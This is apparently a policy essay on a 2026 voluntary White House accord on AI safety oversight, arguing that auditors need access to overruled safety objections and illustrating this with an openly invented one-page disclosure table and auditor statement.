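On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed a voluntary agreement with President Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator should each check that this monitoring works. An independent board committee should receive everyone's reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

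The accord creates no new legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration on 3 December. Each is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for its safety controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by that date, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

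The auditors could therefore start work a month before there are minimum standards to check. They have no deadline for finishing (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 6 December 2026). The first board reviews may take place before any auditor has reported.

Nothing in the reported terms entitles the auditors to see disputed release decisions or requires anyone to publish their findings. The auditors are supposed to check whether the controls work, which is separate from whether the company acts on the results. If a company's tests correctly identified a dangerous model and its reviewers asked for a delay, the chief executive could release the model anyway, and the auditor could still truthfully report that the tests had worked.

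An auditor might come across such a case while checking whether the company had fixed the problems it found. How much the auditor sees will depend largely on the contract. To check override figures, an auditor would need the reviewers' unedited assessments, private interviews with them and the right to publish a statement that executives can't rewrite. The companies could add these terms now, since they are just hiring auditors. Microsoft, which already publishes its review totals, isn't among the six.

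### A one-page annual disclosure

The form below uses the imaginary company's earlier figures, with invented details where needed. It leaves out product and reviewer names and gives revenue only as a percentage. The board committee would receive the full log, and a regulator could receive details of the most severe overruled objections in confidence.

| Safety reviews completed this year | Number |
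|---|---|
| No change requested | 120 |
| Minor alteration | 48 |
| Agreed material change | 12 |
| Override | 13, of which 12 were still in force at the end of the year |
| Overruled objection | 7 |
| Total | 200 |
| Launches or tests that began before their review ended | 2 |
| Changes that an outside body required | 0 |

| Who decided the contested cases | Cases | Reviewers won |
|---|---|---|
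| Chief executive | 5 | 1 (20%) |
| Heads of product groups | 15 | 12 (80%) |
| All contested cases | 20 | 13 (65%) |
| All contested cases, weighted by expected revenue | | 10% |

Reviewers rate the severity of each objection before they know the decision, so nobody can downgrade it afterwards. The last column shows how often the person who settled the dispute had also been pushing for the launch.

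| Severity of overruled objections | Number | Decided by someone who had pushed for the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Critical: could contribute to deaths or a large-scale attack | 1 | 0 |
| Serious: could cause lasting harm to individual users | 2 | 1 |
| Moderate: could cause limited harm that the company can reverse | 4 | 3 |

Auditor's statement:

> The board's safety committee hired the auditor for a fixed term of five years. The auditor read the reviewers' original assessments in all 20 contested cases and in a random sample of 60 others, and agreed with the company's classification in all but two. In both, the company had recorded an override, but the auditor found no evidence that the product team had opposed the change. Without those two cases, the reviewers' success rate would be 11 out of 18, or 61%. The auditor also searched staff messages about ten randomly chosen launches and found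 24 objections, one of which was missing from the log. The company has added it, and the figures above include it. Fifteen reviewers spoke to the auditor in private, and two said they had held back an objection because they expected to lose. The auditor did not assess whether the company's decisions were right.
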